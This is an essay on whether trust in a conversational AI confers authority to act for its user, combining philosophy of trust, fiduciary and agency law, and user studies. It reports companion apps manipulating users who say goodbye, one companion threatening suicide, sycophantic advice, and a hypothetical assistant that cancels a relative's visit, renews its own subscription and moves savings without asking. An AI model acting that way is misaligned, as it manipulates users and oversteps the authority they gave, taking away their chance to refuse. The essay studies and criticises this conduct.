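# Whether trust in a conversational AI gives it authority to act for the user

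## What trust, authority and fiduciary duty mean

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most users want facts or help with paperwork, but *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes some who return to the same assistant over weeks and months for advice, emotional support and companionship. A system that serves as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of comfort is a companion chatbot, whether or not its maker designed it for that.

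Some conversational AIs can now act as well as talk. OpenClaw, an open-source program launched in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. So a program that someone confides in may also have access to her inbox and her money. Does her trust in it entitle it to act for her? People have long asked the same question about friends, doctors, lawyers and trustees, and most of the terms for discussing it come from the philosophy and law of those relationships.

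### Reliance, trust and deference

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. People rely on alarm clocks, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out, a broken clock disappoints them without betraying them. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what else it involves.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits, but if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. Similarly, customers who no longer trust a shop after someone has poisoned its food may still rely on it and buy there, because they count on the security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit.

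Critics argue that expecting goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view, which requires a commitment by the trusted party, whatever their motives. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and the office comes to expect her leftovers, she betrays nobody by eating it all one day, because she never committed to sharing. A definition that allows for both views is that trust means willingly leaving something one cares about to another's discretion, in the expectation of goodwill or commitment.

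Users may only be able to rely on a chatbot, not trust it. In her lectures *Trust*, Baier (1991) used a "well-programmed robot" as an example of something dependable but not trustworthy. If that holds for chatbots, an argument from trust to authority fails at its first step. But many users would say that they trust the system, and Baier does count companies, such as the one behind the chatbot, among the parties that people can trust. It seems fairer to assume that users do trust the chatbot and ask whether that trust gives it authority.

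Deference, by contrast, means letting someone else's judgement replace one's own on a question. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without studying the scans defers to the doctor about what is wrong with her, but she can still refuse the operation.

### Baier's case that trust hands over power

Baier starts from the fact that nobody can look after everything they value by themselves. People have to leave their health, children and reputation within reach of others who could harm them. She therefore treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B needs room to judge how best to look after C. A reader for the journal objected that a child sent to post a letter has no such room. Baier replied that the child may find the mailbox sealed, and that the parent trusts him to do something sensible, such as bring the letter home.

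On Baier's account, to trust is to let another party take care of something one cares about, where taking care involves discretion. In her 1991 lectures she put it more strongly, saying that "to trust is to give discretionary powers to the trusted" and to let them decide how to advance one's welfare on a given matter. Taken literally, this nearly settles the question about AI, because a user who trusts a system with her welfare has already given it the power to decide how to serve her, and a signature or permission screen could add little. This is the strongest reason to think that trust contains a grant of power, and anyone who denies that it does needs to answer Baier's argument.

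In Baier's account, a person who trusts someone entrusts them with a particular thing and nothing beyond it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. A friend who hears someone's troubles has received, in Baier's phrase, "knowledge of my affairs, not their management", and she may be guilty of impertinence if she tries to remove the cause of the worry without asking. Talking to a companion chatbot at night looks much like confiding in that friend.

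"Powers" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the ability to affect someone or the authority to act for her. In one of Baier's examples, a reader walks into a deserted library and trusts the strangers there with her safety. They have the opportunity to hurt her and some discretion about how to behave, but this doesn't entitle them to sign things in her name. Baier thinks that if one of them seized her from behind to teach her to be more careful, the reader would demand to know why her long-term safety was any of their business.

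Trust and authority also begin differently. Baier observes that trust "often has no definite initiation" and grows slowly, and that it can be unconscious, or unwelcome to the person who receives it. A grant of authority usually requires an act that both sides can recognise. Baier's account of trust keeps the limits and discretion involved in entrusting but deliberately leaves out the formality. This makes it a better description of trust but less useful as a theory of authorisation, which she wasn't offering.

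### Effective power, authority to act for someone, authority over someone

Effective power is influence that settles what someone does, whether or not anyone has a right to that influence. A thief who knows a card's PIN has effective power over the account. An adviser has it over a client who signs whatever he recommends. Lawyers call it epistemic dependence when someone accepts trusted advice without checking it, so that the adviser in effect decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a similar distinction about states. It distinguishes de facto authority, which exists where people generally obey because many of them believe the state has a right to rule, from normative authority, which exists only where the state has that right.

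Authority to act for someone is a power to do things that count as that person's own acts. When a buyer's agent signs a contract, for example, the contract binds the buyer. The power comes from an authorisation, which is usually consent but sometimes a statute or a court order. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, Miller (2013) argues that this kind of power makes rightful what would otherwise be wrongful, and that it has nothing to do with strength or influence. A thief and an agent can make the same bank transfer, but only the thief commits a wrong. Miller also describes the power as derivative, because it comes from the legal capacity of the person who grants it (or of a benefactor), and specific, because it extends only as far as the grant.

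Authority over someone is the standing to tell them what to do, so that the instruction is itself a reason to comply. An employee whose manager assigns her the late shift has a reason to work it even if the early shift would have been better. Advice is weaker, in that a doctor's opinion gives a patient a reason to believe something but leaves her to decide what to do about it.

In ordinary life, a person can have one of these three without the others. An estate agent may have authority to sign for a seller but not to give her orders. A manager can order an employee to work late but can't sell her car. A persuasive friend may have more influence than either, but no authority. Because an agent's valid decision binds the person he acts for, Miller describes fiduciaries as having authority over their beneficiaries. But a contract the agent signs can bind the seller without her obeying anyone.

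Users seem to distinguish between taking an AI's advice and letting it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 121 participants three AI advisers. One matched the participant's measured values in its recommendations, one in its reasons, and one in both. Participants then considered new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, let draft a message, or let act for them. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting.

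In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, average trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the students' wish to be asked first reached 4.65. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but produced no such reaction. The researchers suspect that the email was different because other people see it and nobody can take it back. Students also objected to actions whose results they rated as successful, because the agent had gone beyond what they would have authorised. The researchers call this response delegation regret.

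Both studies were short, and neither involved a companion chatbot. Someone who has talked to one every night for months may mind much less when it acts without asking, but minding less doesn't necessarily mean they have agreed to it.

### Duties and powers

A fiduciary is someone who holds discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it loyally for that person, the beneficiary. Lawyers, trustees, company directors and guardians are standard examples. Loyalty is a strict legal duty. The fiduciary must pursue only the beneficiary's interests, must avoid conflicts of interest, and loses any profit made by breaching the duty. Lange also lists duties of care, good faith and candour.

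Trust can place duties on the trusted party without giving that party the power to act for the person who trusts them. Suppose a woman leaves her house key with a neighbour. He now has a duty to keep it safe, and perhaps to ring her if he sees water coming under the door, but he has no power to let the house, even on good terms. Similarly, users may trust chatbots much as clients trust lawyers, but that trust alone does not give chatbots a lawyer's power to act for a client.

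Power can also exist without trust. Someone may sign a power of attorney in favour of a brother she distrusts because no one else lives nearby, and he can still use it. Miller and Harding, in *Fiduciaries and Trust*, report the philosopher Paul Faulkner's view that consent, which one person expresses and the other recognises, transfers the power, while trust helps explain why the first person consented. Miller's own "fiduciary powers theory" likewise starts with the authorisation and derives the duties from it, though scholars dispute how far trust can be a source of those duties. Faulkner gives trust a larger part where a fiduciary relationship arises without express consent. He suggests that a family bond and deep trust can then justify presuming consent. A defender of the chatbot's authority would have to extend this exception to cover chatbots.

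### User, system and provider

Lange argues that a person's relationship with a chatbot always includes the developer as a third party, because the developer decides how the system behaves, what persona it has, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can change all of this later. "Provider" here means whichever company trains, hosts or revises the system. Where several companies share control of the system, Lange assigns each the duties that go with the part it controls.

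Only a person or a body with legal personality, such as a company, can owe a legal duty or answer for it in court. AI systems have no such status in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its draft statement on AI harms started from the premise that people and businesses can be responsible but an AI system cannot. The final statement concluded that existing law can largely deal with such harms, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). In the United States, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run by itself. Unless such schemes succeed, any duty towards a user falls on a person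 or a company, usually the provider.

### Dana and her assistant

Dana, a hypothetical user, has talked every night for eight months with a companion assistant that can use her messages, calendar and payment card. The assistant then does four things she has not asked for. It has effective power in each case, since the message goes out and the payment goes through, but its authority to act for her is in doubt.

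- **(a) It cancels her sister's visit by message.** The sister will take the decision as Dana's. The assistant has the means to send messages and knows a great deal about the family. Does that access, or eight months of closeness, allow it to speak for her?
- **(b) It renews its own premium subscription.** The money goes to the provider. Dana might well have renewed anyway. May a system that she trusts spend her money to its provider's advantage, and would her likely agreement make any difference?
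- **(c) It moves $2,000 from her savings to pay a debt.** Suppose that this was the sensible thing to do, and that Dana had been putting it off. Does being right about someone's money confer a right to move it?
- **(d) It calls her emergency contact after she speaks of suicide.** The call discloses something that she said in confidence, and waiting for her permission might cost her life. Can danger stand in for consent, and if it can, what else may the assistant do besides make the call?

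## How reliance on a chatbot becomes deference

A person may start by asking a chatbot for train times and end by leaving her husband because it told her to. She might move from reliance to deference by telling the chatbot more about herself, growing attached to it, taking its advice and eventually letting it decide. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and in different people, so the full sequence is still partly a guess.

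Many people have at least begun to rely on chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Far more had used general assistants such as ChatGPT than products built for companionship. A national survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion.

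### Disclosure, memory and warmth

People find it easy to confide in chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop in which users feel the chatbot won't judge them, receive affirming replies, disclose more, and so become closer to it and more reliant on it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, even though the researchers had deliberately made some versions of the chatbot cold. The other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50.

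But the process may start with habitual use rather than disclosure. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had made the chatbot a large part of their daily lives at the start later confided in it more and used it more for companionship. Those who had confided a lot at the start kept confiding, but this didn't predict heavier use or more companionship later. These results cover only the 37% who answered the second survey.

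Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial to test the effects of a chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the open model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the replies friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

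Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and their sense of being understood by 10. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, while the most effusive version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that a typical recent model was fairly close to the moderate setting.

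Warmth did much less to make people act on what the model told them. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, following its advice and using its information. Warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by almost 9, and the gap grew over the month. Some of that gap may exist only because a chat about housing policy gives people little to act on. Still, the result suggests that a plain-spoken assistant could gain considerable influence over someone who brings it personal problems.

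Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed when the model remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but they did not find it more likeable, and their attachment was mostly unchanged. Kirk and colleagues suspect that warmth creates an illusion of being known, because participants rated the warm versions as more personalised even when those versions had no memory. The model also had much less to remember from a month of short chats than Dana's has from the eight months she has spent confiding in it.

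### Attachment, and companions that resist a goodbye

Psychologists use "attachment" for a bond with someone who gives comfort in distress and whose loss causes grief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots. It points out that an attachment figure also serves as a secure base, which helps a person feel safe enough to pursue her own goals. A good bond should therefore make someone more independent, so attachment by itself is not a sign of deference.

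Kirk and colleagues found reasons to doubt that bonds with chatbots work this way. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Their sense of being understood also declined, while their sadness at parting grew, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm version, compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one. These findings come from weekly and daily ratings, not clinical diagnoses.

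Some companion apps also make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. In some, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it implied that it would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently avoid them.

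De Freitas and colleagues then tried these replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a companion. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. After a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. The other tactics worked too, though less well. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and three quarters of the people in them had repeated that they wanted to leave.

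This is unusually clean evidence of effective power, because the replies changed what people did without giving them anything they enjoyed. But the power it shows is very small. The effect lasted about a minute, the companion was new to participants, and they said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

Guilt might matter more in a long relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues doubted that a 15-minute chat could produce much of it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions while aged 18 to 25, and 13 shared parts of their chat histories. The companions asked users to look after them, coaxed them into staying and sometimes begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The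 researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their companions, so these accounts don't show how common this behavior is.

### Loneliness and well-being

De Freitas and colleagues also report, citing their own earlier research, that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, followed students through a university semester. Loneliness fell in both groups as students settled in, but it fell faster among those with the AI, and their sense of belonging rose. Both effects were small (0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units).

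*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end they were slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

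Heavier users in that trial ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who trusted it more were also more dependent. Fang and colleagues didn't assign anyone a level of trust or an amount of use, so these results don't establish cause. Trust may lead to dependence, or dependent people may report more trust.

Fang and colleagues assigned participants to different chatbot formats and conversation topics. Participants given an expressive, emotionally engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than those given plain text, and those assigned daily personal conversations ended up less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that personal topics increased reliance. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a felt need for the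 chatbot, whereas Kirk and colleagues' reliance measure included acting on its advice, which people can do without missing the chatbot.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after getting AI back, they were still less lonely and felt more autonomous and competent. The participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may not represent other users, and they knew how long they had gone without it, which could have affected their answers.

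Most of the users had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This matters for deference because other people are a check on any adviser, and someone who stops asking them loses a second opinion.

Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being a year later, mainly because they spent less time with people. The associations were weak and the study was observational. In a randomised study, Kirk and colleagues found that a month with warm models neither helped nor harmed emotional and social health. The average effects on well-being are therefore close to zero, but some isolated people could still be much better or worse off.

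### Following advice

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested whether people do what a chatbot advises. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

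Participants in eight of the groups discussed their chosen subject with the model, and those in the ninth, the control, talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the researchers had prompted the model to be especially careful, whether its advice was concrete or general, and whether it had access to the participant's answers and personal details. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, 0.09% of what the model wrote, and the researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

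Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. No other variation made a reliable difference.

Participants followed advice almost as often when more was at stake. The researchers had a model score each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and participants followed more than 60% of even the high-stakes advice. Of those who described their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. These figures give little sign that people check advice more carefully before making a big change than a small one.

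However, a person can follow advice without deferring to it, because she may have thought about it and agreed. Participants who said after the conversation that they meant to follow the advice were much more likely to do so. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted the advice when the justification was bad, so they were presumably reading the justifications. The measure of "following advice" must also include some very minor things, since three in five people in the hobby group were counted as following it after a chat about gardening or guitars.

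Luettgau and colleagues also did not compare GPT-4o with a human adviser or with no adviser. They found that one conversation was often enough to influence what people reported doing, but they can't tell whether a friend would have influenced them less.

The advice had no lasting benefit for how people felt. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and there was no difference between the groups at follow-up. People who followed advice reported higher well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and motivated people may be more likely both to act and to improve. The trial also leaves out the users people worry about most. It tested one short conversation with a general sample, while the lawsuits over alleged harm mostly concern vulnerable people and long use.

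### Advice that agrees with the user

Chatbots also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, put thousands of personal questions to 11 models. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

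In the second of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other experiment, with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, produced larger effects in the same directions.

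A user can defer to the sycophantic model even though it strengthens the opinion she already had. A person who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants an outside view, so she may take the chatbot's agreement as independent support and, because of it, not ring her brother to apologise when she otherwise would have. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic model more because it agreed with them, even where most outsiders thought they were wrong, so we should be careful about treating trust in a system as a sign that the system deserves it.

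The effect on other relationships may build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults. Some had 12 conversations about personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and others used no AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came to find interacting with other people more effortful.

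Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between how sycophantic GPT-4o was and whether people followed its advice, although a later exploratory analysis did link flattery to following the advice.

### Handing over decisions

In the last step, the user lets the chatbot decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic.

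To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models instead of people to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those about technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three of these measure "disempowerment potential", the researchers' term for the chance that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. The other four measure conditions that might make such outcomes more likely. The model then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

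| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral questions to it | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
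| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to it as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

These severe cases are rare, but milder ones are more common in conversations about people's private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the first three scales, compared with under 1% of those about software.

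In the cases of authority projection, users called Claude "Master", "daddy" or "guru" and asked its permission in matters of daily routine, money, relationships and physical safety, with phrases such as "may I" and "can I". Highly dependent users consulted it before almost everything, including "should I shower or eat first". These phrases are illustrative wording from the model's summaries, not exact quotations. Some of the exchanges were role-play, and one flagged group consisted of users who had made Claude call *them* master, so the count probably includes people who weren't deferring.

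In one pattern, other users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send these verbatim or nearly so and came straight back for the next one, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges.

In a group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, and that they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048%.

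The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. So a user's satisfaction at the time is poor evidence that she would still agree to the chatbot's influence if she knew where it led. However, users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

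Sharma and colleagues do not think deference is harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, patients often treat doctors as authorities, and some adults freely enter relationships in which another person takes charge. In their view, deference is harmful when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit her own values. By their definition, even a consultation with a good doctor has disempowerment potential, since the doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands. The rates in the table therefore count cases where harm was possible, and most of them may have led to no harm.

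The transcripts can't show how often actual harm occurred. People rarely state their values in a chat, and someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They looked at each conversation in isolation, studied only one company's product, and acknowledge that the model's summaries were sometimes unfaithful. They also counted conversations rather than people, so one dependent user may account for many of them. Disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or their rating habits had changed.

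As attachment and authority projection became more severe, signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values became more common. These two conditions had the strongest links to such signs of the four. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on whether closeness leads to deference, but it is a correlation, and the same model rated both sides of it from the same text.

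### How much power, and over whom

Chatbots have effective power over some users, ranging from a minute's delay in closing an app to influence over every decision they make. The experiments show that chatbots cause the weaker effects in ordinary people within weeks. The strongest cases come from transcripts, and nobody can tell from these how much of a person's dependence the chatbot caused and how much arose because the person was already desperate and leaned on whatever was available.

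If Dana is like the people in these studies, she would probably follow her assistant's advice to pay off the debt, and she might let it write to her sister. She might also be pleased with it at the time. But the people who regretted their messages had sent them themselves, so they could have changed their minds first. Dana may not have that chance, because her assistant can send the message without her.

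## How one party gains the power to act for another

If Dana had asked a friend to cancel her sister's visit, her sister would be right to treat the message as Dana's own, but she would be wrong to do so if a stranger had picked up Dana's phone and typed the same words. The difference is what Dana had agreed with the sender beforehand. Lawyers have worked out in some detail what such an agreement needs.

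### Borrowing someone's legal capacity

*The Fiduciary Relationship* (Miller, 2013) bases the fiduciary powers theory on legal capacity, meaning the things a person can do in law, such as making a contract, selling a house or managing property. A fiduciary exercises one of these capacities for another person and stands in for that person within the limits of the grant. If a neighbour sells Dana's car, the buyer needs to know whether Dana lent him her own legal capacity to sell it, however skilled or kind he is.

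Miller describes three ways one party can gain the power to act for another. Usually the person who has the capacity shows that she consents and the other party accepts, as when a client signs a lawyer's retainer. Acceptance matters because nobody can force a doctor to take on a patient. The law can also confer the power directly, as it does on parents. In rare cases, where express consent is unnecessary or impossible, a fiduciary can acquire the power by undertaking to act, as when a doctor gives emergency treatment to an adult who can't decide for herself and has nobody to decide for her.

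In the case of the cancelled visit, only Dana's consent could give her assistant the power to act for her. No court or statute has given it authority over her family life, and she is able to answer a question about her own weekend. Its provider may have advertised that it will "take care of everything", and that promise might create duties, but an offer to act for someone gives no power to do so until that person accepts it.

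Judges often identify fiduciary relationships by features such as dependence, vulnerability, trust and confidence. According to Miller, the beneficiary depends on the fiduciary because he holds power to act for her and she can suffer if he misuses it. Her dependence results from the grant of that power, so it can't also be the source of the grant. Depending heavily on an adviser therefore isn't enough to make the adviser an agent.

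Other scholars define the power more broadly. Tamar Frankel, whom Miller cites, takes it to mean an ability to make changes that affect the other person, and Dana's assistant can make many such changes. Frankel's definition may be better for deciding who should owe duties, since anyone who can ruin Dana ought to be careful with her whether or not she signed anything. It is less useful for deciding whether a buyer now owns her car. Frankel also holds that the fiduciary obtains the power from the other person or a third party, so merely having the ability is not enough.

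Miller also points out that a fiduciary decides, within his mandate, whether, when and how to act, which makes him more than a proxy. Dana's assistant made this kind of decision when it concluded that the visit should not happen and announced this in her name. It therefore needed broader permission than someone who only passes on a message in her own words.

### What agency law requires

According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law, an agency begins when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. If Dana asks her friend Marcus to sell her car and he agrees, he becomes her agent. Her private wish that he would sell it would not make him her agent, and neither would her high opinion of him. Dana also stays in charge, so if she tells him not to sell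 to a dealer, he must obey even if he thinks this is foolish.

Marcus's actual authority covers whatever he can reasonably believe Dana wants him to do, judging by what she has said and done. Permission to sell the car lets him advertise it and offer test drives, but not sell her bicycle.

Apparent authority depends instead on whether something Dana did gives the buyer reason to believe that Marcus can act for her. Suppose she tells a buyer that Marcus is handling the sale, but has privately told Marcus not to accept less than $8,000. If he sells for $7,500, Dana has to honour the deal, and Marcus is liable to her for ignoring her limit. If he had made up his role, she would normally owe the buyer nothing.

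Dana can withdraw the authority at any time by telling Marcus, even if she promised to leave the sale with him for a month. She might owe him compensation for breaking the promise, but he no longer has authority to sell. A buyer who hasn't heard about the withdrawal may still be entitled to rely on Marcus, so Dana should tell the buyer too.

None of this requires a formal document. Conduct can show consent, and so can silence when most people would have objected. If Marcus has turned down Dana's invitations for years, and she has known and not complained, he probably has authority to turn down the next one. That authority comes from a history of similar acts that Dana knew about and let stand. Close friends do build up such histories, so this is the best argument agency law offers to someone who thinks closeness can create authority. But Marcus could have listened to her troubles every night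 for eight months without acquiring any authority, and the same is true of the assistant if all it had done until now was talk.

### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that authorises someone to act for its maker, often in all her financial affairs. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many American states have adopted, requires the document to grant certain powers expressly, including the power to make gifts, to create or change a trust, or to change who inherits a pension or an insurance payment. A general grant does not cover these acts because they could empty or redirect the maker's estate.

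England goes further with the lasting power of attorney, which can continue after its maker, the donor, loses the ability to decide for herself. An independent person must certify that the donor understands the document and the scope of the authority it gives, and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make her sign. This person can't be the attorney or a member of the donor's or attorney's family. The document takes effect only after a public office registers it.

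People usually give these powers to a husband, a wife or a grown child, and seldom to a stranger. Closeness does not give these relatives authority, so they still need a document. The English certificate exists largely because of them, since the people a donor trusts and depends on are also best placed to put pressure on her.

The American model act makes one allowance for family. An attorney authorized to make gifts normally can't give the principal's property to himself unless he is her spouse, ancestor or descendant. Kinship can therefore widen a power already granted, but this rule gives no authority to a son whose mother has signed nothing.

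### Faulkner's case for trust

In *Fiduciary Grounds and Reasons* (2020), Paul Faulkner starts from Miller's theory but argues that it involves trust throughout. On his account, one party gains the power to act for another mainly through mutual or presumed consent, and both involve trust.

In the argument about mutual consent that Miller and Harding report, a person who authorises a fiduciary willingly becomes dependent on him. Faulkner thinks we can presume that she does so with a trusting expectation, meaning that she counts on him to carry out the task partly because she has trusted him with it. Trust would then be part of the act of authorising, not just a feeling that came before it.

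One way to test whether trust or consent gives a person the power to act for another is to consider cases where only one is present. A woman who signs a power of attorney for a brother she distrusts still gives him that power. A man who trusts his sister completely, but has never asked her to do anything about his flat, hasn't given her the power to sell it. In both cases, the power depends on consent. People often consent because they trust someone, but they might also do so for convenience or because they have no one better.

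Faulkner could reply that a grant signed without trust is a deviant case, like a promise made by someone who doesn't mean to keep it. The insincere promise still binds, but we couldn't make sense of promising if nobody ever meant it. Similarly, people might never have developed the practice of authorising each other without a good deal of trust. That seems plausible, but it only explains why the practice exists. A grant signed without trust still transfers the power, so trust isn't what makes a particular grant valid.

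Faulkner also concludes that a fiduciary's reason to act for the beneficiary is ultimately "third personal". Philosophers call a reason second-personal when it depends on one person addressing another, as in "you asked me to". A third-personal reason, such as another person's need, doesn't depend on anyone's demand. If Faulkner is right, someone given power over a friend's savings should look after them for reasons beyond her instructions. But this concerns how he should use the power once he has it.

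Presumed consent is more promising for a defender of the chatbot. It covers fiduciaries who act by undertaking or decree, and in these cases Faulkner accepts a family bond and deep trust in place of express agreement. If a daughter started managing her father's bills after a stroke left him unable to communicate, people would naturally say that he would have agreed, because she is his daughter and he has always counted on her. Could a defender make a similar argument for Dana's assistant?

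The father can't answer, so somebody has to guess what he would want or leave the bills unpaid. But Dana's assistant could have asked her, "Shall I tell your sister not to come?" and waited until she next looked at her phone. When asking is this easy, presuming consent mostly takes away the user's chance to say no.

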